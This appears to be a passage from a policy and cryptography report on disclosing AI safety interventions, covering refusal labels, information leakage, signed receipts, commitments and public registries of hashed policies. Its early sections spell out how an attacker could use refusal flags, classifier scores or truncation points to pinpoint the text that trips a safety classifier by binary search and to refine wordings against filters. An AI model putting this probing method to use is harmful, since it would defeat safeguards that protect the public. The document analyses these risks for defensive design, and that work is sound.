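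A label chosen from *N* equally likely categories carries log₂ *N* bits, or about 2.3 bits for five categories. An attacker usually learns less than that. Someone who asks for help with an exploit already expects "cyber" if the request fails, so she learns hardly anything from the label beyond what she learned from the flag. The flag is therefore a bigger security problem than the label. The label is most informative to people who didn't expect it, such as a biologist who gets "cyber" because of a script in an attached file.

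Other details can leak much more than either. The table gives the most information one reply could carry, assuming every possible value is equally likely.

| What the reply reveals | Possible values | Maximum leak |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whether the safeguard fired | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of five categories | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| A score to one decimal place | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| One of four severity levels for each of four harms | 256 | 8 bits |
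| Where a 1,000-token answer stopped | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| A score to eight decimal places | 100 million | 26.6 bits |

The precise score helps an attacker most, because it shows whether a new wording helped even when the filter blocked both versions. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.91, she can keep going in the same direction, whereas a flag alone would show only that both attempts failed. The stopping point matters because, when an output filter cuts off a streamed answer, the user can see roughly which passage triggered it. If the answer comes in one piece from a fallback model, Anthropic leaves out the unfinished text but still records how many tokens the first model had produced.

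Even one bit per request can reveal a lot after a few requests. Suppose exactly one line in a student's 1,024-line file sets off the classifier. She sends half the file. If the flag fires, the line is in that half, and if not, it is in the other. Each request halves the number of lines left to check, so she finds the line in only ten requests, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. An attacker can use the same method. Real classifiers are harder to search because they judge passages in context and may react to several lines together. Finding the line also doesn't show how to disguise it.

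Providers even encourage honest users to revise their requests. Anthropic tells people who switch back to a Fable model after a block that editing their previous message "often helps". OpenAI suggests leaving out exploit details that a defensive task doesn't need, but adds that rewording doesn't change whether it allows a request. Providers can't easily give honest users a second try without also giving attackers one.

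A provider can still limit the number of attempts or make them expensive. Anthropic charges for refusals in the "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" categories, where it measures few false alarms. It doesn't charge for "cyber" or "general_harms" refusals that come before any output, so a cyber attacker pays nothing for them, though they still count towards her rate limit. If Anthropic charged for these "cyber" refusals, it would deter her but also bill many security professionals for the classifier's mistakes.

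For its strongest cybersecurity models, OpenAI monitors suspicious activity and may temporarily limit access once that activity passes certain thresholds. This lets a provider keep its labels informative while making it harder to collect many of them, but it can also restrict people whose legitimate work looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a harsher measure. When the company is highly confident that a violation occurred, it blocks the individual user's identifier in a developer's product. It "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so an explanation would not restore access for a user blocked by mistake.

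### Ways to leak less

If a provider merged Anthropic's five categories into a single "safety" label, each flagged request would reveal up to 2.3 fewer bits. This would add little security, because attackers mostly need the flag itself, which would remain, but honest users would lose a good deal. Without the specific label, the biologist would look for the problem in her biology and never check the script. She also wouldn't know which exemption to apply for, since Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program doesn't help with a biology block.

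Merging the labels might not even hide the category. According to Anthropic, biology and frontier LLM requests to Fable models currently go to Opus 5, offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and attempts to extract reasoning get no fallback. Anyone who sees Opus 4.8 take over can therefore infer that the request was flagged as cybersecurity. To hide the category, Anthropic would have to send all flagged requests to one model or stop telling users which model wrote their answers.

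Reporting interventions a day late would slow an attacker by only one day. The student's ten rounds of halving would take ten days, but an attacker can send ten requests at once. She numbers the lines from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number in binary, with ten digits. Her first request contains every line whose first digit is 1, her second every line whose second digit is 1, and so on. A day later, the pattern of flags gives her the number of the line she is looking for. Delay also works only for interventions that don't show, because the user notices a refusal immediately.

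The delay may hurt the honest user more. She has probably acted on the answer by the time she learns that a safeguard weakened it. If the delay were longer than 30 days, Anthropic would usually have deleted the traffic she needed to contest the intervention.

OpenAI sometimes delays the answer instead. If a user may be breaking its rules, OpenAI can hold back the streamed text until additional checks finish, and if the checks don't pass, the user receives nothing. The user then can't see where the answer stopped. The pause can still suggest that the account or the request has attracted attention, but a slow server can cause the same pause, so honest users can't be sure what it means.

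The provider could also report only totals. Suppose someone sends 100 requests near the threshold in a month. A flag on each could reveal up to 100 bits, while a monthly total, a number from 0 to 100, reveals at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. But an attacker with 100 accounts could send one request from each and recover up to 100 bits, so the protection depends on how well the provider prevents fake accounts.

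A total is nearly useless to someone contesting a false alarm because it doesn't identify the request. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a replier whose standing is unclear guessed that an HTML and CSS editor the user had been building might have set off an automated check. The replier pointed the user to the appeal form and added that detailed information about the detection "may not always be available". The guess may be wrong, but the user had little else to use in an appeal. When a specific request is repeatedly blocked, OpenAI asks people to send support the exact message, the model, the time and the request's ID. Someone who has only a monthly total could not supply these details.

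Random noise is worse for honest users because the safeguard fires so rarely that even a little noise makes most notices false, while an attacker is only slowed. Suppose the provider misreports whether it intervened in a random 10% of cases. An attacker near the threshold then gets 1 − *H*(0.1) = 0.53 bits per request instead of 1, so she needs about twice as many requests. But if the safeguard flags 300 of a million ordinary requests, the provider sends 270 correct notices and 99,970 false ones (10% of the other 999,700), so only about one notice in 370 is true.

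The provider could avoid false notices by adding noise to the threshold instead. Each notice would then be true, but two people sending the same borderline request could get different treatment, which conflicts with the equal-treatment claim. The attacker could also repeat a request until it got through, unless the provider derived the noise from the request's wording.

The remaining option is to give fuller detail to users the provider has checked. A verified security researcher might see the score and the passage that triggered the classifier, while everyone else sees only "cyber". If the details leaked, the provider would know which users had been shown them. Current programs mainly offer access rather than explanation. OpenAI's Daybreak program, for example, reduces refusals for approved users once they have turned it on for the request. Verification helps people who have an employer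 or a laboratory to vouch for them. The chemistry teacher might qualify, but a hobbyist or a student would probably get only the short label. A thief who took over a verified account would also see the fuller detail.

Of these measures, limiting repeated attempts and giving verified users fuller detail seem the most worthwhile, because they target people who collect many answers. Hiding the label itself mainly hurts users flagged by mistake.

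It is also reasonable to limit how much explanation anyone gets. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that when it declines something for child-safety reasons, it should give the principle but not the cues it noticed or where the line is, because describing the line teaches people to work around it. Naming the category similarly shows the user which rule applied without revealing how the classifier recognised the case.

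### How a provider could game truthful labels

A dishonest provider can hide why it refused a request without lying if one of its categories is vague enough. Anthropic defines "general_harms" as any usage-policy area outside the four named ones. Google has codes called OTHER and BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED. Providers need a catch-all because no list covers every case, and a rare kind of refusal might reveal too much if it had its own label. But a company that wanted to hide a politically motivated filter could write a vague clause into its policy and file the refusals under the catch-all, and every label would be accurate. spokes-wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), a third-party summary from 11 June, lists only the four specific categories, so Anthropic seems to have added "general_harms" later. The addition may well have made the labels more informative, if those refusals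 previously had no category.

One defence is to publish how often each label appears. If the catch-all covers 2% of refusals, it is probably being used only for cases the other labels don't fit, but if it covers 60%, the labels explain little about most refusals. A provider could publish these shares without revealing anything about individual requests.

A label's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. On 6 August 2026 Anthropic updated the biology classifier for Fable models in its own apps and on its own platform, and said that versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow later. Until they did, two customers could send the same request to the same model and receive different decisions under the same "bio" label. The update's purpose seems benign. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges the drawbacks of blocking researchers' requests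 and defends the practice on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. But a provider could widen a category in the same way, and users would see only that the "bio" label appeared more often.

Google avoids this for its adjustable filters by not changing them after releasing the model they belong to, so developers can compare this month's ratings with last month's. A safeguard against new attacks has to change, but its label could include a version number, and the provider could put a hash of that version's definition on record so that it couldn't later rewrite the definition undetected.

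A label can also obscure motives even when it stays the same, as "frontier_llm" does. Anthropic has given both a safety reason and a contractual reason for this restriction, but its current API documentation mentions only the contractual one. Both reasons may be sincere. A user who receives the label learns which subject caused the refusal, but not whether the company was protecting the public or its market.

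The simplest trick is to use a milder label than the true one. A provider could cut off an answer with a safety filter and report that the answer had reached its maximum length. The user could catch this by counting the tokens. But suppose a request passes the provider's cybersecurity classifier, a commercial filter stops it, and the provider labels the intervention "cyber". The user would find this much harder to catch, because she can't run either filter.

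Selective labelling is even harder to detect. A request to optimise software for training models across many machines might trigger both a cybersecurity and a frontier LLM classifier, but Anthropic's responses can name only one category. Either label would be true. The choice affects which fallback model answers and whether the refusal incurs a charge, since "frontier_llm" refusals do and early "cyber" refusals don't. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picks labels to collect the charge, and the amounts are small. A provider could remove the doubt by returning every category triggered, which would leak slightly more information, or by publishing a fixed order of priority.

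### The European duty to give reasons

Social media companies face a similar problem when they remove posts. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires hosting services to send a "clear and specific" statement of reasons to a user whose content they restrict. The statement must cover what the company did and for how long, the facts it relied on, and whether it used automated tools. It must also identify the law or contract term involved, explain why the content breaks it, and explain how the user can contest the decision.

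This is far more information than the word "cyber", but the company doesn't have to reveal a classifier's weights or threshold. To guard against people who would abuse the explanation, the law doesn't require a statement for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which in practice means spam.

The duty probably does not cover most hidden interventions by chatbots. The Act defines a hosting service as one that stores information supplied by its users at their request. A chatbot that keeps people's conversations may meet that definition, for those conversations at least. However, Article 17 applies only to certain restrictions, such as removing or demoting a user's content, suspending all or part of the service, or closing an account. An account ban fits well, but a guarded answer does not, because the provider wrote the answer and removed nothing the user supplied. A lawyer could argue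 that switching someone to a weaker model because of what they typed is a partial suspension of the service, but the text gives that reading little support. A banned user therefore has a decent claim to a statement of reasons, while the chemistry teacher has a weak one.

The Act's duty to run an internal complaints system is even less likely to help her. That duty applies to online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, and her conversation was private.

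### Whether partial disclosure misleads people

If users see some interventions, they may assume that they have seen them all. In *ReaLLM*, a project for an AI safety course, HassanNejad warns that partial disclosure "could be worse than none" because users can't verify that a disclosed prompt is complete. The project includes a prototype chatbot that displays its whole system prompt, with a side panel suggesting which parts may have influenced the current answer. HassanNejad did not evaluate the prototype, so the project provides no evidence about how people react.

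HassanNejad cites mixed evidence from experiments on explanations for other kinds of AI advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people relied too much on a model when they could see how it worked. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could reduce it when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. A category label does little to help anyone check an answer. It can prompt the teacher to look elsewhere for storage advice, but it doesn't identify which sentence to distrust.

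Neumann and colleagues' survey doesn't settle the matter either, because it measured whether people wanted transparency, not whether they drew correct conclusions from it. A more useful experiment would give people a mix of altered and unaltered answers, show labels to only some of the people, and have everyone guess which answers the provider had changed. If those who saw labels did worse than the rest on the unlabelled answers, HassanNejad's worry would be justified.

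Users can already make that mistake. Anthropic labels refusals and fallbacks, but a reminder can enter a conversation without either. A developer used to seeing "cyber" or "bio" could easily take an unlabelled answer to mean that no safeguard was involved. A provider that uses labels should therefore also state which kinds of intervention it does not label. That would correct the misunderstanding with almost no loss of security, although users would still have to trust the provider that the list was complete.

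## How would a provider commit to an intervention now and reveal it later?

When the chemistry teacher's provider tells her that a "chemistry" safeguard affected her answer, she can't verify the claim, and the provider could change its account later. A commitment would fix that account at the moment the provider intervenes. The cryptography is old and takes little compute. The harder problems are deciding what the record must contain and making sure that someone other than the provider can get it opened.

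### Hiding and binding

According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the secret, and binding, so that its owner can't open it to a different secret. In the commitment *C* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*), where *m* is the secret, the salt *r* makes it hiding and the hash function *H* makes it binding.

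If a provider left out the salt and published *H*(category) for each intervention, using Anthropic's five labels, an outsider could find the category in at most five guesses by hashing "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm", "reasoning_extraction" and "general_harms" and seeing which result matched. With a random 128-bit salt, the outsider has to guess the salt as well as the label. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible salts, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10<sup>19</sup> years.

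The provider also needs a fresh salt for every commitment. If it reused one, identical labels would produce identical hashes, and users who compared hashes could tell which of their conversations had the same label. Opening one commitment would also reveal the salt used in all the others.

Anthropic already runs a large commitment system for security flaws that its models find in open-source software. It publishes a hash of each report, then releases the details after the software's maintainers have had time to fix the flaw. *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields that go into the hash, and they don't include a salt. This probably does little harm, because an outsider would have to guess a long technical description and the steps for reproducing the flaw exactly. The same design would fail for a five-way label, or for a reminder whose wording had leaked.

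The provider must also publish an exact rule for turning a record into bytes. Without one, an extra space would make an honest opening fail. A careless rule for joining fields could also let two different records produce the same string. Anthropic's rule uses a standard data format with sorted field names and no spaces between elements.

No commitment can both hide its text perfectly and bind the provider to it perfectly. If only one text could match *C*, anyone with unlimited computing power could find it by searching. If several texts could match, a provider with unlimited computing power could find a second one and reveal that instead. So every scheme relies on at least one of these searches taking too long to finish, and a search that is too long today may become feasible while records that have to last for decades are still in use.

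### Tying the commitment to one conversation

A commitment on its own shows only that a text existed. To connect it to the teacher's conversation, the provider can put it in a receipt and sign the whole. Before she sends her request *x*, her software picks a long random number *n*, which cryptographers call a nonce, and sends it along. The provider returns the answer *y* with

*R* = (*H*(*n* ‖ *x*), *H*(*n* ‖ *y*), *C*, *t*)

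and a signature on *R*, where *t* is the time.

The hash of the request stops the provider from later producing a milder reminder and claiming it belonged to her conversation. The hash of the answer keeps the provider from denying what it sent and her from doctoring it. The provider doesn't know *n* until her request arrives, so it can't prepare receipts in advance or give the same one to two people who asked the same question. A stranger who finds the receipt can't test guesses about what she asked, because *n* isn't written in it.

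The time is the weakest part, because the provider supplies it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges this in its ledger of security flaws, where the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. To prove that a hash existed on a particular day, someone would need their own copy of the page. The teacher can send her receipt to an independent timestamping service, which signs it with the current time and never sees her conversation.

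*EigenAI* (2026) describes a similar receipt. Its operator signs hashes of the request and the output together with the model's identifier, then posts the receipt and an encrypted copy of the conversation to a shared data store.

For commitments alone, the provider doesn't need to keep the conversation, because the teacher has her request and answer. The provider has to store only the salt and a note of which reminder it used. At 16 bytes each, the salts for a billion answers would take up only 16 gigabytes.

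### Why untouched answers need receipts too

The provider has to sign a receipt for every answer, because if it issued receipts only for altered answers, having one would reveal the intervention. An attacker could then use receipts to search for a classifier's boundary, as she can with visible refusals. When the provider has changed nothing, it commits to the word "none" with a fresh salt. A SHA-256 commitment is 32 bytes long whether it contains "none" or a 3,000-word prompt, so the receipts look alike.

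The number of commitments can also reveal hidden interventions. If the provider adds one commitment for each reminder, a receipt with two commitments shows that there were two reminders. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), an internet standard for signed records, addresses this with decoy digests, extra hashes that correspond to no real field and hide how many fields a record has. A provider could put eight hashes in every receipt and fill the unused places with decoys.

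The provider must also open commitments for untouched and altered records on the same timetable. If it opened every "none" on request to reassure people, a user could infer from any delay that her record contained something else.

### AEX, a receipt for existing APIs

*AEX* (Guan, March 2026) specifies a receipt format in enough detail for programmers to implement it. Guan was mainly motivated by resellers, and cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues that found 17 unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models. Researchers had used these services in 187 papers. The auditors tested some of the services' endpoints, and 45.83% of those failed a check of the model's identity.

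AEX leaves the ordinary answer unchanged and adds a signed object to it. Guan calls this object an attestation, but it needs no secure hardware and works as a receipt. It can contain three commitments:

- The request commitment is a hash of what the user sent. She can choose to cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. With the last option, the hash also records which of those fields she left out, so a gateway can't quietly fill one in.
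- The effective-request commitment is optional. It is a hash of the request after the provider has filled in defaults or a trusted intermediary has rewritten it.
- The output commitment is a hash of the complete answer.

The effective-request commitment comes closest to recording injected text, but it would hide it badly. AEX computes it with the same user-chosen nonce as the request commitment. If the teacher suspected that her provider had appended one of five known reminders, she could build the five possible requests, hash each and compare the results with the commitment. Guan describes the effective request as "publicly explainable", so AEX was presumably never meant to conceal it. Guan also warns that outsiders can guess predictable contents from their hashes. A provider that wanted to record secret text in AEX would have to add its own salted commitment.

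Most chatbots stream their answers in small chunks, and AEX links these in a hash chain. The chain starts from the request commitment *q* and the effective-request commitment *e* (or *q* again if there is no *e*). Leaving out some fixed labels, the rule is

chain<sub>0</sub> = *H*(*q* ‖ *e*)

chain<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(chain<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *H*(*i* ‖ chunk<sub>*i*</sub>))

The provider signs the last value, which is the output commitment. If a gateway drops the fourth chunk, swaps two chunks or changes a word, every later value changes and the final check fails. The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way. If the stream then breaks off, the user can still prove that the part she received was genuine, and her software can report "truncated" rather than "tampered with". A provider that stops an answer on purpose can still send a signed last chunk, which would help her tell a safety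 filter from a bad connection.

Gateways often have good reasons to change a request or an answer, for instance to remove a customer's phone number. AEX has each trusted intermediary sign a receipt containing the hashes from before and after the change and the name of the policy it applied. These receipts must form an unbroken chain from the original request to the effective one, and a similar chain covers changes to the answer. Once an intermediary has rewritten the answer, AEX forbids checkpoints, because a signature on the first half of the original doesn't authenticate the first half of the new version. The user learns who made a change and under which policy, but not whether the change was sensible. Guan also points out that this information can be revealing. A policy named "chemistry-reminder" would disclose the intervention's category.

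A dishonest service could try to avoid all this by sending no receipt with answers it doesn't want to account for. The user's software might treat the service as an older server and accept the answer, which is a silent downgrade. AEX lets the user mark the receipt as required, and a service that can't supply one should then return an error. But AEX doesn't include this setting in the request hash, so a gateway could remove it without causing a mismatch. The user's software should therefore reject any answer without a receipt.

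Guan built a prototype with a simulated provider on a single machine. All 100 benchmark runs passed verification, and the checks took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. The tests didn't include real networks or traffic, but they suggest that users wouldn't notice the delay from hashing and signing.

Guan states that AEX does not prove the absence of hidden prompts, hidden document retrieval or hidden policy systems, or prove which model weights ran. If the company lies in the receipt it signs, the user can prove only that the company signed it. AEX therefore provides strong evidence of a gateway tampering with an honest provider's answers, but weak evidence about the provider itself.

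### Opening part of a record

The provider may be willing to tell the teacher that the category was chemistry without showing her the reminder. It can do this by committing to each field separately. The standard by Fett and colleagues was designed for problems like proving that you are over 18 without revealing your birthday. The issuer of an identity card signs a list of salted hashes, one for each field. To disclose a field, the cardholder sends its name, value and salt, and the checker hashes them and looks for the result in the signed list.

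Each field needs its own salt. If the provider used one salt for the whole record, opening "category: chemistry" would also give the teacher the salt she needed to test guesses about every other field. She could guess the customer's status, with values such as "free plan" and "verified life scientist", in a few tries. The standard also requires the issuer to hide the original order of named fields, because otherwise the third hash in every receipt might always be the customer's status.

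For longer records, the provider can use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry with its own salt to make a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one value, the root, is left. The root commits the provider to every entry. To open one of 1,024 entries, the provider reveals that entry, its salt and the ten neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. With SHA-256, those ten hashes total 320 bytes.

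A provider could use such a tree to reveal one line of a long system prompt, but one line can mislead. For example, the provider might reveal "Help with the safe handling of acids" but not the next line, "unless the user mentions a school". It would be safer to make a whole reminder the smallest unit the provider can reveal, and to let an auditor read the rest of the prompt.

The provider also needs to commit before the checker chooses what to inspect. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) uses a hash tree to catch providers that secretly serve a cheaper model. In SVIP, an earlier scheme, the checker asked for evidence after the provider had answered, so a provider could serve the cheap model to its users and run the advertised one only for the check. In Liu's scheme, the provider first commits to a summary of the model's internal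 activity at each token, and the checker then chooses which positions to open. This added at most 2.1% to the running time when the system handled 32 requests together, and 18.5% when it handled them one at a time. A provider recording hidden text would compute far less, since it would hash the text without analysing the model's activity.

### What could trigger an opening

If the provider opens a reminder's wording for the teacher, she can post it online, where everyone who might receive the same reminder can read it. The provider can still open a category for one person, but it has to keep shared wording closed until the wording is no longer sensitive, or show it only to someone bound to secrecy.

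A fixed reveal date suits wording that the provider has retired, and outsiders can easily see when the provider misses it. Anthropic reveals its security records in stages. Readers first see only the hash and the date, then the severity once the maintainers have the report, and finally the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. A provider could similarly reveal an intervention's category after a month and its wording a year after replacing it.

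The teacher could get an answer sooner by complaining, but attackers can complain too. If the provider opened the record immediately after every complaint, attackers would learn as much as they would from a visible flag. The provider could limit each account to a few complaints, or send complaints to an auditor who reads the reminder and tells the teacher only whether it matched the published policy.

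An auditor can also start the process. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider returns a commitment with every answer, and the auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. The auditor identifies themselves only after receiving the answer, when the provider can no longer change its commitment. The provider must then prove that it ran the model it promised. For this proof, it stores about 1 kilobyte of data per token, even for the largest open models, and it may delete the data after a set period if nobody requests an audit.

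That adds up to a megabyte for a 1,000-token answer, compared with 16 bytes for a salt. A provider that keeps richer evidence will want to delete it sooner, so it might be gone when a court case begins two years after the conversation. The provider could keep the salts and the retired reminders for many years and the bulky evidence for only a few weeks, and state both periods in the receipt.

### How a provider could get around its own commitments

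The simplest way for a provider to evade a commitment is to refuse to open it. Nothing about the hash forces it to, and the provider can always say that an opening would help attackers. Encrypted messaging has a way around a similar problem. Facebook can't read encrypted messages, so it uses message franking to handle reports of abuse. The sender's app commits to each message, and the recipient gets the opening along with the text. If the message is abusive, the recipient forwards both to Facebook, which can check that the sender wrote it. The sender can't prevent this by refusing to open the commitment, because the recipient already has the opening.

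To keep the reminder hidden from the teacher, the provider can encrypt the opening (the reminder and the salt) so that only a named auditor can read it, and give her this sealed copy. If she complains, she passes the copy to the auditor, who can check it against *C* without the provider's cooperation. The provider's signature should cover the sealed copy, so that the provider can't blame her if the contents turn out to be invalid. Answers without a reminder need sealed copies of the same length, so that the copy doesn't reveal whether there was a reminder.

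Grubbs's *Message Franking* describes a vulnerability in Facebook's implementation that arose because the encryption didn't bind the sender to a single message. Ordinary encryption often lacks this binding property, so a provider shouldn't treat an encrypted copy as a commitment in itself.

Sealed copies also solve the problem of a provider saying it has lost the salt. A provider without sealed copies could instead derive every salt from one master key and the receipt's serial number. It could then lose a salt only by losing the key, so it would have a hard time explaining why it could open every record except the embarrassing ones. But anyone who stole the key could test guesses against every commitment the provider had made, so the provider would need to guard it as closely as its signing key.

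A provider could mislead more subtly by committing to 1,000 interventions, opening only the 50 records that make it look careful, and presenting them as evidence of transparency. To prevent this, someone else can choose which records to open after the provider has committed to all of them. If 20 of the 1,000 would embarrass the provider, a random choice of 50 has nearly a two-in-three chance of including at least one.

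Anthropic's ledger partly protects against this. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, and Anthropic never removes a hash, so anyone can count the unopened ones. But Anthropic can mark an entry as withdrawn, for example because the finding duplicated a known issue. If it does so before the reveal, the public sees only the hash, the date and the fact of the withdrawal. This exception is reasonable for software flaws, but a provider that applied it to hidden prompts could withdraw whatever it didn't want to explain, unless an auditor had to approve each withdrawal.

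Even a receipt tied to the conversation can't show that the model received the committed reminder. Liu says the hash tree also doesn't prove that the committed data came from processing the user's request. Something else has to connect the commitment to the computation, such as secure hardware or the kind of proof that *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes, which covers hidden prompts and injected text.

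A receipt also doesn't stop the provider from giving different users different commitments to the same policy. A public log in which everyone sees the same list of commitments would prevent this.

### Signatures and secrets that must last for years

A record that a court may need in 2036 has to stay secure through ten years of progress in breaking codes. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't say which algorithms are affected. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half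 of 2027, instead of several years from now.

If attackers broke the signature scheme behind the receipts, they could forge a receipt with any date on it. The provider could then dismiss genuine receipts as forgeries, and the teacher's evidence would lose most of its value. To prevent this, she can have an independent service timestamp her receipts using a newer scheme while the old one is still secure. Anybody who later produces an "old" receipt without such a timestamp will face suspicion. The provider can also sign each receipt twice, under an older scheme and a post-quantum one, so that a forger has to break both.

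Guan requires every AEX implementation to support the Ed25519 signature scheme. It is unclear from the joint statement whether Ed25519 is affected, but it isn't one of the post-quantum standards that the companies cleared. AEX receipts identify the algorithm and key they use, which should make it easier to change schemes. The National Security Agency (NSA) advises building in this kind of flexibility, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

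Binding holds up better over time. If a provider could find two texts with the same hash, it could commit to both at once and later reveal whichever suited it. But it would have to find the pair before committing, because finding a second text to match an existing hash is much harder. A commitment made this year therefore stays binding even if someone discovers a way to find such pairs in 2030, unless the provider already knew the method when it committed.

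That exception used to seem far-fetched, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be obvious candidates to issue receipts, now know of weaknesses that the people relying on those receipts don't. Both have good reasons for withholding the details, and nothing suggests that either would exploit the weaknesses. Still, users would be wise to prefer receipts that use algorithms chosen by outside experts, and receipts that an independent party has also signed.

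A provider cannot fix weak hiding later, because anyone can copy a published commitment or a sealed reminder today and attack the copy in ten years. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

The provider can nearly remove this risk for the commitment itself by using a longer salt. With a 512-bit salt and SHA-256, roughly 2<sup>256</sup> salts will match *C* for any text an attacker tries. As long as the hash function spreads its outputs evenly, even unlimited computing power couldn't show which text was real. Each receipt would be 48 bytes longer than with a 128-bit salt.

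The sealed copy lacks this protection. The auditor must be able to decrypt it, so anyone who breaks the encryption can read it too. The provider should encrypt it with a post-quantum scheme and keep it out of public logs. For most reminders, such as instructions for discussing nitric acid, little damage would result if someone broke the encryption years later, because few people in 2036 will care about them. A description of exactly which pathogen questions a classifier misses could stay dangerous for much longer, so the provider would do better to show it to an auditor in person than to hand out encrypted copies.

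## What does a public registry of hashed policies add?

The chemistry teacher's receipt ties her provider to one reminder in one conversation. From the receipt alone, she can't tell whether a colleague who asked the same question fell under the same rules, or whether the provider wrote the reminder that morning. To find out, she needs a policy registry, which is a public, append-only list of hashes of the prompts, classifiers and rules a provider may use. "Append-only" means the provider can add entries, but outsiders can detect if it changes or removes an old one.

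If a provider posted the hashes on a web page, it could later edit the page, and readers would notice only if they had kept full copies and compared them. Engineers solved this problem for web certificates more than ten years ago with a kind of log that lets a phone check a list of a million entries using less than a kilobyte of data.

### How an append-only log works

The log is a hash tree, like the one a provider can use to open part of a record. Each entry is a leaf, and the log's operator signs and publishes the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the specification for certificate logs, work through a tree with seven entries. If *h*<sub>1–2</sub> stands for the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and so on, the root is

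*H*(*H*(*h*<sub>1–2</sub> ‖ *H*(*h*<sub>3</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>4</sub>)) ‖ *h*<sub>5–7</sub>)

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 4, the operator sends *h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>1–2</sub> and *h*<sub>5–7</sub>. The checker hashes entry 4 herself, combines that hash with those three values in order, and compares the result with the signed root. The specification puts one byte in front of leaves and a different byte in front of inner nodes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an inner node as an entry.

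Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2<sup>20</sup>) needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Downloading every leaf hash instead would take about 34 megabytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the teacher saved the root, *H*(*h*<sub>1–2</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>3</sub>), when the log had three entries, and the log now has seven. The operator sends her *h*<sub>1–2</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub> and *h*<sub>5–7</sub>. She computes the old root from the first two and the new root from all four. If they match the root she saved and the log's current root, the first three entries are unchanged. For a million entries, this proof has at most 21 hashes.

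Neither proof helps if the operator keeps two logs and shows one to the teacher and the other to her colleague, because each log can be internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They treat each log as a trusted third party in their specification and leave the remedy to other work.

The usual remedy is independent witnesses. A witness is an organisation that stores the last root it signed, asks the operator for a consistency proof between that root and the new one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. The teacher's software accepts a root only if, say, five of seven witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need ten signatures in total, so at least three of the seven witnesses would have to sign both.

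### What certificate logs have caught

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a certain key belongs to that domain. This system is weak because many authorities can vouch for any domain. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates.

That attack prompted Certificate Transparency, a system in which authorities submit their certificates to public logs. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the certificate soon. Apple requires the logs it recognises to do so within 24 hours. Many browsers reject a certificate that lacks proof from at least two logs. A domain's owner can find a bad certificate in the logs, although the logs don't stop an authority from issuing one.

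*Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that in September 2015 Google found that an authority owned by Symantec had issued a pre-certificate (a version submitted to the logs before the final one) for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google then found several more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec searched again and reported another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

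A public list revealed almost immediately that the company's first count of its own mistakes was too low by a factor of about a hundred. When xAI investigated its own prompt changes in 2025, outsiders had no comparable list to check its account against.

But a public log helps only if someone checks it. From February 2024 to August 2025 Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. Fina said they were internal tests. The certificates appeared in the public logs. Cloudflare operates such logs and sells alerts based on them, but it learned of the problem only when outsiders reported it in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons. Its system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, it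 hadn't filtered out the many routine entries, and because there were so many, it had left alerts off for some domains. Staff also misjudged the first two reports.

Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Most software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't check the logs, so Fina could have left the certificates out of them and the software would still have worked. A policy registry also depends on the user's software, which has to refuse answers that don't point to an entry.

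### Apple's log of AI software

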